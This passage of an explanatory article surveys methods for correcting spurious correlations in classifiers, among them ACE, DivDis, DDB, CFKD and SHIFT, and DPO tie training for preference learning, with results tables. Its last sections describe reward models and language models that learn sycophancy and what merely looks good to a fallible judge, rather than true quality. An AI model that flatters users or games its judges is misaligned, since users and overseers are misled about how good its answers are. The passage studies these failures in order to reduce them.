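| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
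| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

ACE with the higher bound leads DivDis by 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy, which is well within the spread of the DivDis results. Its advantage in recognising backgrounds is much clearer. The test labels again determined which head counted as the bird classifier. A few target labels could probably have been enough to choose between the two heads, but a user would still have to obtain them.

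Lee and colleagues reported higher worst-group accuracy for DivDis on the same dataset, 85.6% when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they chose them by average accuracy. Daniels and colleagues chose settings without any target labels, which may explain part of the difference. Their test is stricter and matches the situation of someone who has no labelled minority samples.

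Aligned AI partly funded the research on ACE, two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company, and the paper lists the method as patent pending. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the results, which makes tests by other groups especially valuable. Benoit and colleagues independently tested DivDis and D-BAT, but they did so before ACE appeared.

### Disagreement over irrelevant features

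Two classifiers can also disagree because of something unrelated to either concept. Suppose the target photographs are slightly darker than the source photographs. A second classifier could use the background, like the first, but reverse its prediction whenever a photograph is that dark. It would fit the source data and disagree with the first classifier throughout the target without using the bird at all.

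Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling source from target inputs is easier than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues list the same weakness as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal features for source and target inputs, which would make it harder for the heads to exploit them.

Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement guarantees little by itself. For n target inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the source data, where any two agree on at most half of the target inputs and none is right on more than half. For example, if two inputs both have the true label 1, the three classifiers could predict (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With 100 inputs, there could be 199 such classifiers.

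These experiments usually use two classifiers, so the methods' success must also depend on something else. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the network's inductive biases must favour useful features, just as they help ordinary training generalise to new samples from the source.

More classifiers might seem an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on their collages of four small images. These were the best accuracies that any head reached for each image, compared with an upper bound:

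| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle or other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads worked better than two, but even with four, no head learned much about the hardest image. On Waterbirds-CC, however, Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they went from two heads to five. DivDis performed worse with as many as 64 heads.

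### Dependence on the network

Because the network's tendencies matter so much, Benoit and colleagues varied its architecture and pretraining (its earlier training on other images). They used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday items in several styles. Replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with its second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

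No network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection that researchers often use to compare networks, did not reliably predict which networks would do well. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did poorly in all the disagreement tests.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this for D-BAT with two architectures: a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without the special layers for processing images. They found one labelling rule that an MLP learns easily and another that suits a ResNet-18. In the labelled images, both rules always matched the true label. They then prepared two unlabelled sets:

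| Unlabelled set | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's rule is always wrong, the ResNet's is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's rule is always wrong, the MLP's is right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each architecture did well only when the rule it tended to learn was always wrong on the unlabelled data. D-BAT's second network then learned the true rule by disagreeing with the first. When the first network's rule was right half the time, disagreeing with it everywhere led to accuracy close to chance. These unlabelled sets are artificial, but they show why a network that works with one unlabelled set may fail with another, even if the labelled data stay the same.

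### Adversarial support-matching

Kehrenberg and colleagues use unlabelled data to train a single classifier that ignores the spurious feature. In their example, the labelled images show purple 2s and green or red 4s, while the unlabelled set contains all combinations of digit and colour. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, the discriminator, receives small sets of these lists and is trained to predict whether they came from the labelled or the unlabelled images.

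If the lists record both digit and colour, the discriminator can recognise an unlabelled set by its green 2s. The encoder is trained to prevent this, which it can do by giving green and purple 2s the same representation. It could also defeat the discriminator by discarding the digit and keeping the colour. To discourage that, the method requires that a classifier can still predict the digit in the labelled images from the encoder's output, and that every set contains the digits in equal proportions. It estimates the digits in the unlabelled images by clustering. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that the method did better than their baselines even without balancing the unlabelled sets.

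If the representations match perfectly, colour provably can no longer be predicted from them for any digit that didn't appear in every colour during training. The labelled images have colour labels as well as digit labels, so there is no choice between classifiers left to make at the end.

This requirement limits the method when the correlation is complete. If there were only two colours and each always appeared with the same digit, the colour labels would repeat the digit labels. Swapping the two sets of labels would change nothing, so the method would have no basis for discarding the colour and keeping the digit. It is better suited to data where the correlation is incomplete, such as a training set that has landbirds on both backgrounds and lacks only waterbirds on land.

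### Finding unlabelled minority inputs

All these methods need minority inputs, although nobody has to label or identify them. The methods therefore help more when minority samples are missing because of where the training data came from than when such cases have not occurred yet. A wildlife camera in a new place can supply unlabelled photographs within days, and another hospital may already have X-rays that combine familiar features in new ways.

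When new cases first appear, they may be too rare to use. In the ACE experiments, each batch contained 64 target inputs, and ACE splits the lower bound between two combinations and rounds the number of inputs down, so any bound below about 3% selects no inputs. Larger batches would reduce this threshold, but the method would still have to find a few conflicting inputs among many ordinary ones. Aligned AI describes its ultimate aim as a method that needs only one such image, or even a hypothetical image that the system predicts.

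Substitutes for the missing inputs may help somewhat in the meantime. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data from the target distribution and then with data from elsewhere. For images that joined a digit to clothing or a vehicle, the substitutes showed the same digits with other kinds of clothing or with objects such as frogs and cats. For the Camelyon17 tumour images, the substitutes came from a different hospital than the test images.

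| Test accuracy | ERM | D-BAT with target inputs | D-BAT with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The substitutes improved on ERM in all three cases, but for the vehicles they provided only about a third of the gain. They worked because they separated the digit from the object it usually appeared with in training. Anyone who deliberately assembles such a set must already have some idea which features need separating.

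## What can be done when someone knows which feature is spurious?

Someone who knows that the background is spurious can separate it from the bird without unlabelled target photographs. They can create new images in which the bird and background conflict, mark the bird in existing images, or remove the background's influence from a trained network. Often, knowing the core feature is enough, because they can then treat everything else in the image as possibly spurious.

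### Generating the missing combinations

The makers of Waterbirds could paste birds onto new scenes because they started from photographs in which someone had already outlined every bird. *DDB* automates a similar edit for ordinary photographs with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text descriptions. It turns a landbird on land into a waterbird on land as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. These are mostly majority images. Of the 2,000 blond people selected this way in CelebA, 1,999 were women.
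2. Learn an artificial word for each class. The image generator itself stays fixed, and only the numbers that represent the word change, until prompts such as "a photo of a [word] bird" reproduce a small set of images from that class.
3. Find the bird with a segmentation program that takes a text prompt, here simply "bird".
4. Replace that region with noise and let the generator fill it in, using the other class's word. The forest stays as it was.
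5. Discard failed edits. The ERM network's confidence in the old class has to drop below the average for that class, and the edited region has to contribute enough to the score of the new class.
6. Retrain the network on the original images and the remaining edits, with extra weight on the edits.

On Waterbirds, the fifth step discarded 924 of 2,412 edited images, leaving 1,488, about six times the number of real minority images. The paper also used MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes.

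| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DDB, keeping all edits | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

As with other methods, the CelebA gain had a price: average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

Before the final training, the user of DDB names the object that determines the label, but doesn't have to name the background. The method still used 20 to 40 minority images per class to learn the artificial words. It took these from the validation set, using group labels, or from the training images with a high loss. A word learned from landbirds in forests might also come to mean "forest", and the generator could then add bits of forest around the new bird.

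An ablation on Waterbirds suggests that these images were helpful but not essential. Without learned words, worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.9% to 93.0% for words learned from 10 to 40 images. So about three quarters of the gain over ERM came from what the generator had already learned about birds. However, the retraining data still included the 240 real minority images, and the experimenters chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The result therefore doesn't show how DDB would perform under complete correlation.

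SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, depends more directly on minority samples because it fine-tunes its generator on the whole training set and imitates the rare clusters in it, but nobody has to name either feature. On MetaShift, it raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%. Luo and colleagues also tried adding the same number of images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion, prompted only with the class name. Worst-group accuracy then fell from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds and hardly changed on CelebA. A general generator probably reproduces the usual combinations unless something directs it to the unusual ones.

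### Rewriting sentence pairs

Text has an advantage here, because a language model can change one fact in a sentence and leave the rest alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) applied this to SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. Each pair has a premise, taken from an image caption, and a hypothesis. A model that saw only the hypotheses was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

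To find the responsible phrases, he scores each pair of adjacent words w for each label l:

score(w, l) = ln(number of times w occurs with l) · ln[ P(l | w) / P(l) ]

The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction", which gives it a score of about 8.2. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of its occurrences have that label, so it scores about 2.2. "Nobody is" is also an example of complete correlation arising naturally in a large dataset. People who needed a false sentence about a picture of swimmers could write that nobody was swimming, while captions of empty pools were presumably rare.

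A language model then edits the premise so that the correct label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it rewrote a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put the trampoline inside, which turns entailment into contradiction. A panel of language models, including the one that wrote the edits, checks each edit, and the pipeline discards any that the panel doesn't unanimously accept. In the new pairs, each suspicious phrase occurs equally often with two different labels, so it no longer helps to choose between them.

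Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small network on 14,631 original pairs, their edited versions, and an equal number of ordinary pairs redrawn each training round. Consistency, the share of cases in which the network correctly labeled both an original pair and its edited version, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

Consistency is stricter than accuracy. A model that used only the hypothesis would score zero, because it would give the same answer twice when the right answers differ. The original network's 63.5% therefore shows that it already used the premise in most cases. However, the test edits are not fully independent of the training edits, because the same pipeline produced both and they concentrate on the same kinds of phrase. Consistency also does not measure worst-group accuracy.

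Building this generator required no minority samples. General-purpose language models supplied the knowledge, and a person only checked a sample of the results. This works when the models can reliably identify the core feature, as they mostly can for short captions. It would be harder to justify for X-rays.

### Marking the relevant region

Instead of making new samples, an annotator can indicate which part of each existing image justifies its label. Earlier methods used such marks by adding a penalty to the loss:

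total loss = label loss + λ · ‖attribution − marked region‖

The attribution estimates how much each pixel influenced the network's output. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, give two reasons why attribution penalties often fail to improve on ordinary training: popular attribution methods don't reliably identify what a network uses, and the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

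One alternative splits each training step in two. The first half updates the whole network on the labels as usual. In the second half, the network processes the image once in full and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. A small extra layer then learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the masked one. Only this layer changes in the second half, so the two objectives do not update the same parameters at the same time.

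They tested this on simple drawings and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in the size of their beaks. In one task, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones, and the mark covers a corner or an arc of the head. After training on 100 drawings, the networks had to classify the head shapes without the bodies:

| Training | Accuracy on head shapes alone |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.3% |
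| Labels and attribution penalty | 60.6% |
| Labels and two-step method | 81.3% |

Marks also reduced underspecification. When ten networks were trained on the same 50 drawings, any two agreed on 56.0% of test images with labels alone and on 92.7% with marks.

The test closest to complete correlation added a small square to the top left of every fox drawing and the top right of every cat drawing. Training with marks gave the best accuracy on clean test images at every sample size. But the clean images had no squares, so a network that relied on squares would have to guess. Accuracy could be worse on a minority group (foxes with the cats' square), where the square would lead such a network to the wrong answer.

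The annotator supplies this knowledge when labelling the data and needs to know only the core feature. Tao and Shokri quote 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around a region, so labelling and marking an image costs four times as much as labelling it. They found that marking reduced the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten. At a factor of three, marking would cost more than labelling extra images, unless the images are expensive or, as with a rare disease, unavailable.

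### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), an expert corrects a network's mistakes instead of marking images in advance. For each image, a generator searches for a small, realistic change that makes the trained network, called the student, switch its prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too.

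Suppose a student has learned to recognise smiles by a watermark that is usually bold on pictures of smiling people. The generator takes a picture of someone who isn't smiling and makes the watermark bolder, and the student switches to "smiling". The mouth hasn't changed, so the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". The edited picture shows an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, which is a minority sample. CFKD adds it to the training data and discards the edits that changed the mouth, because those mostly fall in the majority groups. The student then trains on the enlarged set.

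The teacher doesn't have to suspect the watermark beforehand, since the edits reveal it, and the method doesn't need group labels. In an earlier test by its developers, CFKD could reduce the bias even when the minority groups were empty. The generator then has to produce combinations it has not seen, but it can start from a real image and change only one aspect of it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with other methods on very small, skewed datasets:

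- Squares, artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is spurious
- two versions of CelebA, one with smiling as the label and the boldness of an added watermark as the spurious feature, the other with blond hair and gender
- Camelyon17, with tumours as the label and the hospital's colour cast as the spurious feature
- Follicles, 1,507 microscope images in which the maturity of an ovarian follicle determines the label but its size naturally correlates with it.

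For all but Follicles, they made a symmetric version, in which 98% of each class has its usual spurious feature, and an asymmetric version with only one minority group. Each had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group contained eight training images and two validation images. These are the accuracies averaged over the four groups:

| | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
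|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

On symmetric Squares, CFKD led group DRO by 33 points and DFR by 42. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 50.3% for group DRO and 4.8% for DFR. CFKD had the best average on six of the nine datasets, in a comparison that also included two methods that remove a feature from inside the network.

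However, several choices in the experiment favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same dataset, rather than a person, so CFKD benefited indirectly from additional minority samples. DFR had to reuse 32 training images, eight per group, and the student had usually fitted all of them already, which left almost no loss to learn from. Group DRO started from the biased student instead of from scratch. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it trailed by only 1.2 points. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the study is not fully independent.

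CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 was hard to diagnose because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes expertise that the experimenters lacked. At ten seconds per edit, a pathologist would also need 11 hours to review four edits for each of 1,000 images.

### Two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender warn that choosing a model becomes unreliable when the validation set has only two images from each minority group. In such a group, a model's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A symmetric dataset has four minority validation images in total. A model that is right on half of all minority images would get all four right with a probability of 1/16, if its errors are independent. Among 20 such models, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is

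1 − (15/16)²⁰ = 72%

A model that classifies 90% of minority images correctly would have a 34% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong. A search over many settings can therefore pick a lucky model over a better one.

In the experiments on asymmetric Blond, one method did best on the test data when applied at the network's sixth layer, but did best on the validation images when applied at the first. Group DRO and DFR were less affected by this mismatch because they had few settings to tune. CFKD avoids it by choosing the model for which the teacher most often agrees that an edit changed the label, though this relies on the teacher being right.

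### Projecting a feature out of the network

The two further methods in the study act on a network's internal features. P-ClArC assumes that the spurious feature corresponds to a direction v in the list of numbers that some layer computes for each image. It estimates v from images of one class with and without the feature, then replaces each list x with

x − v(v·x) + v(v·z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the feature. Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to movement along v.

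| Average over groups | Before | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% |

P-ClArC improved this average on all nine datasets and required much less compute than CFKD. Both methods require someone to label the spurious feature after the first training run. They also need at least one class that contains images with and without the feature, so they cannot estimate v when the correlation is complete in both classes. One could perhaps estimate v from other images, such as empty forests and lakes.

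Projection also assumes that the core and spurious features have separate directions. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, removing the spurious direction leaves only √(1 − 0.8²) = 60% of the core direction's length.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), a method for language models that can work without any minority samples. In the paper's experiment, a classifier of professions trains on short professional biographies in which gender and profession coincide completely. If every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse a woman, for example, the classifier can tell the professions apart by detecting gender. Like the background rule on Waterbirds, such a classifier would be right half the time on a balanced test set.

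SHIFT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the language model's internal activity.
2. Find the features that have the largest causal effect on its output.
3. Have a person look at the text on which each feature is active and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
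4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Optionally, retrain the final classifier on what remains.

Some of the influential features responded to terms from medicine or academia, while others detected the word "he" or female names. A person can sort these without any examples of male nurses. The activity of individual neurons was too hard to interpret for this, so the comparison gave the neuron version an advantage by using the balanced data to select which neurons to remove.

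*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reused the task and found that SHIFT with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder made the classifier less dependent on gender than earlier baselines did. It also confirmed that setting features to zero brings the largest improvement. However, it replaced the human judge with a search over up to 200 features, guided by the balanced set. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used the same task, automates the choice with a classifier trained to predict gender. Both shortcuts give up SHIFT's main attraction, which is that it works without data that separates gender from profession. Where the two always coincide, a gender classifier trained on the same biographies could just as well pick out features for the profession.

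*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on human judgement but uses a sparse linear classifier to find the influential features. It reports that this method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models.

Retraining after the removal is risky when gender and profession are completely correlated in the training biographies, because any remaining trace of gender, such as a mention of a women's college, still predicts the profession perfectly. The autoencoder also doesn't capture all of the model's activity, and the part it misses may contain information about gender that nobody can inspect.

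Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, projects unwanted directions out of a language model's internal activations while the model learns the new task, so that it has less opportunity to rely on them. Someone still has to decide beforehand which directions are unwanted.

### Unrecognised and inseparable features

Some of these methods show a person what a network relies on, but the person still has to recognise it. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain group labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. This worked well only on Squares. In the symmetric smiling data, the clustering identified 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. On the blond data, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 they followed a black bar that covered part of some images. The experimenters had not planned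 either feature. Both may have been additional shortcuts, and correcting for gender or colour cast would not have removed them.

Other features are easy to recognise but hard to express in the form a method needs. For example, a box can't separate tissue from a colour cast that covers the whole image, the way it can separate a beak from the sky. DDB's segmentation program had trouble outlining the hair of people who were bald or wore hats. On MetaShift, DDB discarded 299 of 400 edited dog photographs, mainly because the dog was tiny or not visible.

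A feature may also be spurious for one class and useful for another. P-ClArC removes the feature for every class, while RR-ClArC can restrict its penalty to particular classes.

### Several shortcuts at once

The max-margin classifier shows how suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reported. Suppose the core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and two spurious features both equal twice the label throughout the training data. The smallest weights that give every training sample a margin of 1 are 1/9 for the core feature and 2/9 for each spurious one. If someone removes the first spurious feature and retrains, they become 1/5 for the core feature and 2/5 for the remaining spurious one. These are the margins on new samples:

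| Sample | Both spurious features available | First one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first misleads | 0.11 | 1 |
| Only the second misleads | 0.11 | −0.6 |
| Both mislead | −0.78 | −0.6 |

Before the first spurious feature is removed, the classifier is right whenever only one of the two spurious features is misleading, because the other one and the core feature together outweigh it. After the removal, the classifier is wrong whenever the second spurious feature is misleading. Both remaining features gain weight, but the core feature doesn't gain enough to outweigh the spurious one. An engineer who tested only for the first shortcut would see a clear improvement.

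Removing both would solve the problem in this example, but someone would have to know about both. Methods that start from the core feature depend less on knowing every spurious one. A mark around a beak excludes the sky, the branch and any watermark, and DDB keeps the whole original background, including parts nobody has noticed. These methods can still miss a shortcut inside the marked region, such as the colour of the plumage.

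CFKD could in principle deal with several shortcuts, one after another. Once the student stops responding to the watermark, the next round of edits has to change something else, and the teacher can reject that too. Delzer and Bender ran only one round, on datasets with one intended shortcut each, so their results do not show whether CFKD can deal with several.

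## Where does the problem arise in training language models?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust its behaviour using human judgements of its answers. They want these judgements to depend on how good an answer is, but a judge can only go by how good it looks. How good an answer is and how good it looks are usually correlated, like bird type and background in Waterbirds.

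### Good answers and answers that look good

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the spurious features that reward models rely on.

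If quality is the core feature and appeal to the judge is the spurious one, what a model can learn from the comparisons depends on the judge's mistakes:

- A judge who sometimes picks a worse answer because it looks better produces wrong labels. Appeal then predicts the labels better than quality does, and more comparisons from the same judge only strengthen the case for appeal.
- A judge who makes no mistakes produces a complete correlation. Every preferred answer is both better and more appealing, so the comparisons do not indicate which property to learn.
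- If someone discovers that an appealing answer is wrong and labels it accordingly, the pair works like a minority sample.

The second case could arise when all the training tasks are easy to check. Examples where quality and appeal differ may appear only later, when the model works on tasks that the judge can't check. This is harder than Waterbirds-CC, where a person could label the bird in a disputed photograph, because the disputed answers here are the ones that people are worst at labelling. A model may also represent the difference between a good answer and a flattering one without using it to choose its answer.

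### What preference training learns

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let Δc and Δs be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one in the core and the spurious feature. The loss for a pair is

−ln σ(m), where m = β(θ_c Δc + θ_s Δs) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

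The weights θ_c and θ_s measure how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and β controls how strongly DPO holds it there. If the margins m stay small, the loss is approximately quadratic and the best weights solve a set of linear equations. With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the mean squares of Δc and Δs are 1, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − Kμ_c) / (1 − K²)

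Here μ_c and μ_s are the average leads, and K is the average of Δc · Δs. The spurious weight therefore has two sources. One is a mean bias, such as preferred answers being longer on average. The other is leakage, which occurs when differences in length and quality go together. These are three examples with length as the spurious feature and the weights in multiples of 2/β:

| Length of the answers | μ_c | μ_s | K | Core weight | Spurious weight |
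|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers are longer, K is zero | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No average difference, but length and quality go together | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Length lead is half the quality lead plus unrelated noise | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the second row, the model learns to penalise length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for updating a model's factual knowledge and acknowledges that cancelling the average difference in style between preferred and rejected answers does not remove this leakage.

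The two sources cancel in the third row. This happens whenever annotators judge only by the core feature and the spurious lead is, on average, proportional to the core lead. The theorem allows such exceptions because the spurious weight is only "generically" nonzero. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarises the result more broadly, claiming that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value. The third row is a counterexample, because longer answers are better on average there but length gets no weight.

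A spurious feature does get weight if it helps predict the winner beyond what the core features can explain. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a small neural network, a hidden quality score determined the preferences. The core features were again imperfect, measuring this score with a lot of noise, while one of the spurious features measured it with very little.

They also prove a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best model for the target distribution. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs, apart from a small effect of regularisation. The other part comes from the difference between the source and target distributions and does not shrink as n grows. In the neural-network experiment, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

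### Tie training

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers with equal true value but different spurious features. Each tie gets a winner at random, and the DPO loss stays the same. Random labels may seem useless, but they penalise any confident preference between the two answers. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

This is 0.69 when the model is indifferent (m = 0) and 1.13 when m = 2, because confidence raises the loss more when the label disagrees with the model than it lowers the loss when the label agrees. Since the answers differ only in spurious features, the model can reduce this loss only by putting less weight on those features.

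Suppose a share α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons, and the rest are ties. If the spurious features vary equally in all directions, with mean square λ₀ in the ordinary pairs and σ² in the ties, tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

With 30% ties, this factor is 0.70 when σ² equals λ₀ and 0.32 when σ² is five times λ₀, so ties with a strong spurious contrast are more useful.

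A tie also provides the outside information needed when a correlation is complete. Making a tie is like pasting a gull onto a forest background, except that the person making it only has to know that the edit doesn't change the answer's value, not which answer is better.

### Hotels and emojis

For a test on a language model, Moya and colleagues generated descriptions of hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better. Other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, almost always favoured the better hotel in training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs, and in two of the three conditions they added ties until these made up 30% of the training data:

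| Training | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| DPO with high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The low-contrast ties gave the slightly better hotel the slightly better spurious details. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the 10-point difference between them in the last column must come from their content. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points when 10% of the training pairs were ties and by 22.3 points when half were.

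Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties to choose when only a few can be added. If a model is already indifferent between two answers, training on that tie changes nothing. One of their methods therefore trains a model without ties, measures its margin on each candidate tie, and keeps those with the largest margins, positive or negative.

They tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on a second task with real prompts and answers. In the second task, one answer was safe and the other unsafe, and the safe one was always preferable. The experimenters inserted blue diamond emojis into both, usually more of them into the safe answer. Removing the emojis from a safe answer produced its tied partner. These are the accuracies with the correlation reversed, for the same Llama model and for Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters:

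| Ties added to 5,000 pairs | Hotels, 1B | Hotels, 4B | Emojis, 1B | Emojis, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 27.2% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 62.6% | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| All 2,000 available | 95.3% | about 82% | 75.5% | about 80% |

Without ties, the smaller model scored 30.5% on the hotels and the larger one 12.7%, so the larger one relied more on the spurious details. But the 4B results come from a single run, and the two models belong to different families, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. Part of each hotel's value was also missing from its description, while the spurious details tracked the full value, so they contained information that the core details did not.

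On the emoji task, adding all the ties lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on data like the training data. With all 2,000 ties, a model that had already been trained on the ordinary hotel pairs reached 80.2% under the reversed correlation, compared with 95.3% for one trained on pairs and ties together from the start. With only 100 ties, starting from the already trained model worked better.

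### Recognising a tie

A reader of the forum post objected that tie training succeeds only by weakening the correlation in the dataset, which seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reader asked how tie training would help when the spurious feature is that an outcome looks good to a fallible judge.

According to the reply, tie training does change the data, but in an especially easy way. Training on pairs of answers that are equally good but not equally appealing reduces the weight the model puts on appeal. Such pairs may be hard to collect, though, and tie training does not help with collecting them. It is meant to correct what a model learns from accurate preferences, not the preferences themselves.

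Suppose developers have a quick judgement and a careful one, and the careful one is closer to the truth. Pairs that tie on the careful judgement but differ on the quick one can teach the model to ignore features that mislead only the quick judgement, but not features that mislead both.

The same mathematics implies that tie training can reduce the weight on quality, because it reduces the weight on whatever differs within a pair. This happens when a judge declares a tie because two answers look equally good, but one contains an error that the judge missed. Moya and colleagues confirmed in simulations that small differences in value do little harm when the spurious differences are much larger. But the differences in value may be large on tasks that the judge can't check.

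In the experiments, the ties were reliable because the experimenters defined the hotels' values or inserted the emojis themselves. For ordinary data, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting answers to vary likely spurious features, such as length and formatting, while preserving the content. They call the automatic construction of ties an open problem. Tie training can also reduce the weight on a feature nobody has named, if it happens to differ within the ties.

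### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or different wordings of a prompt. It uses no human labels because the model produces its own targets. In one version, the model drafts an answer, revises it, and then trains on the revision.

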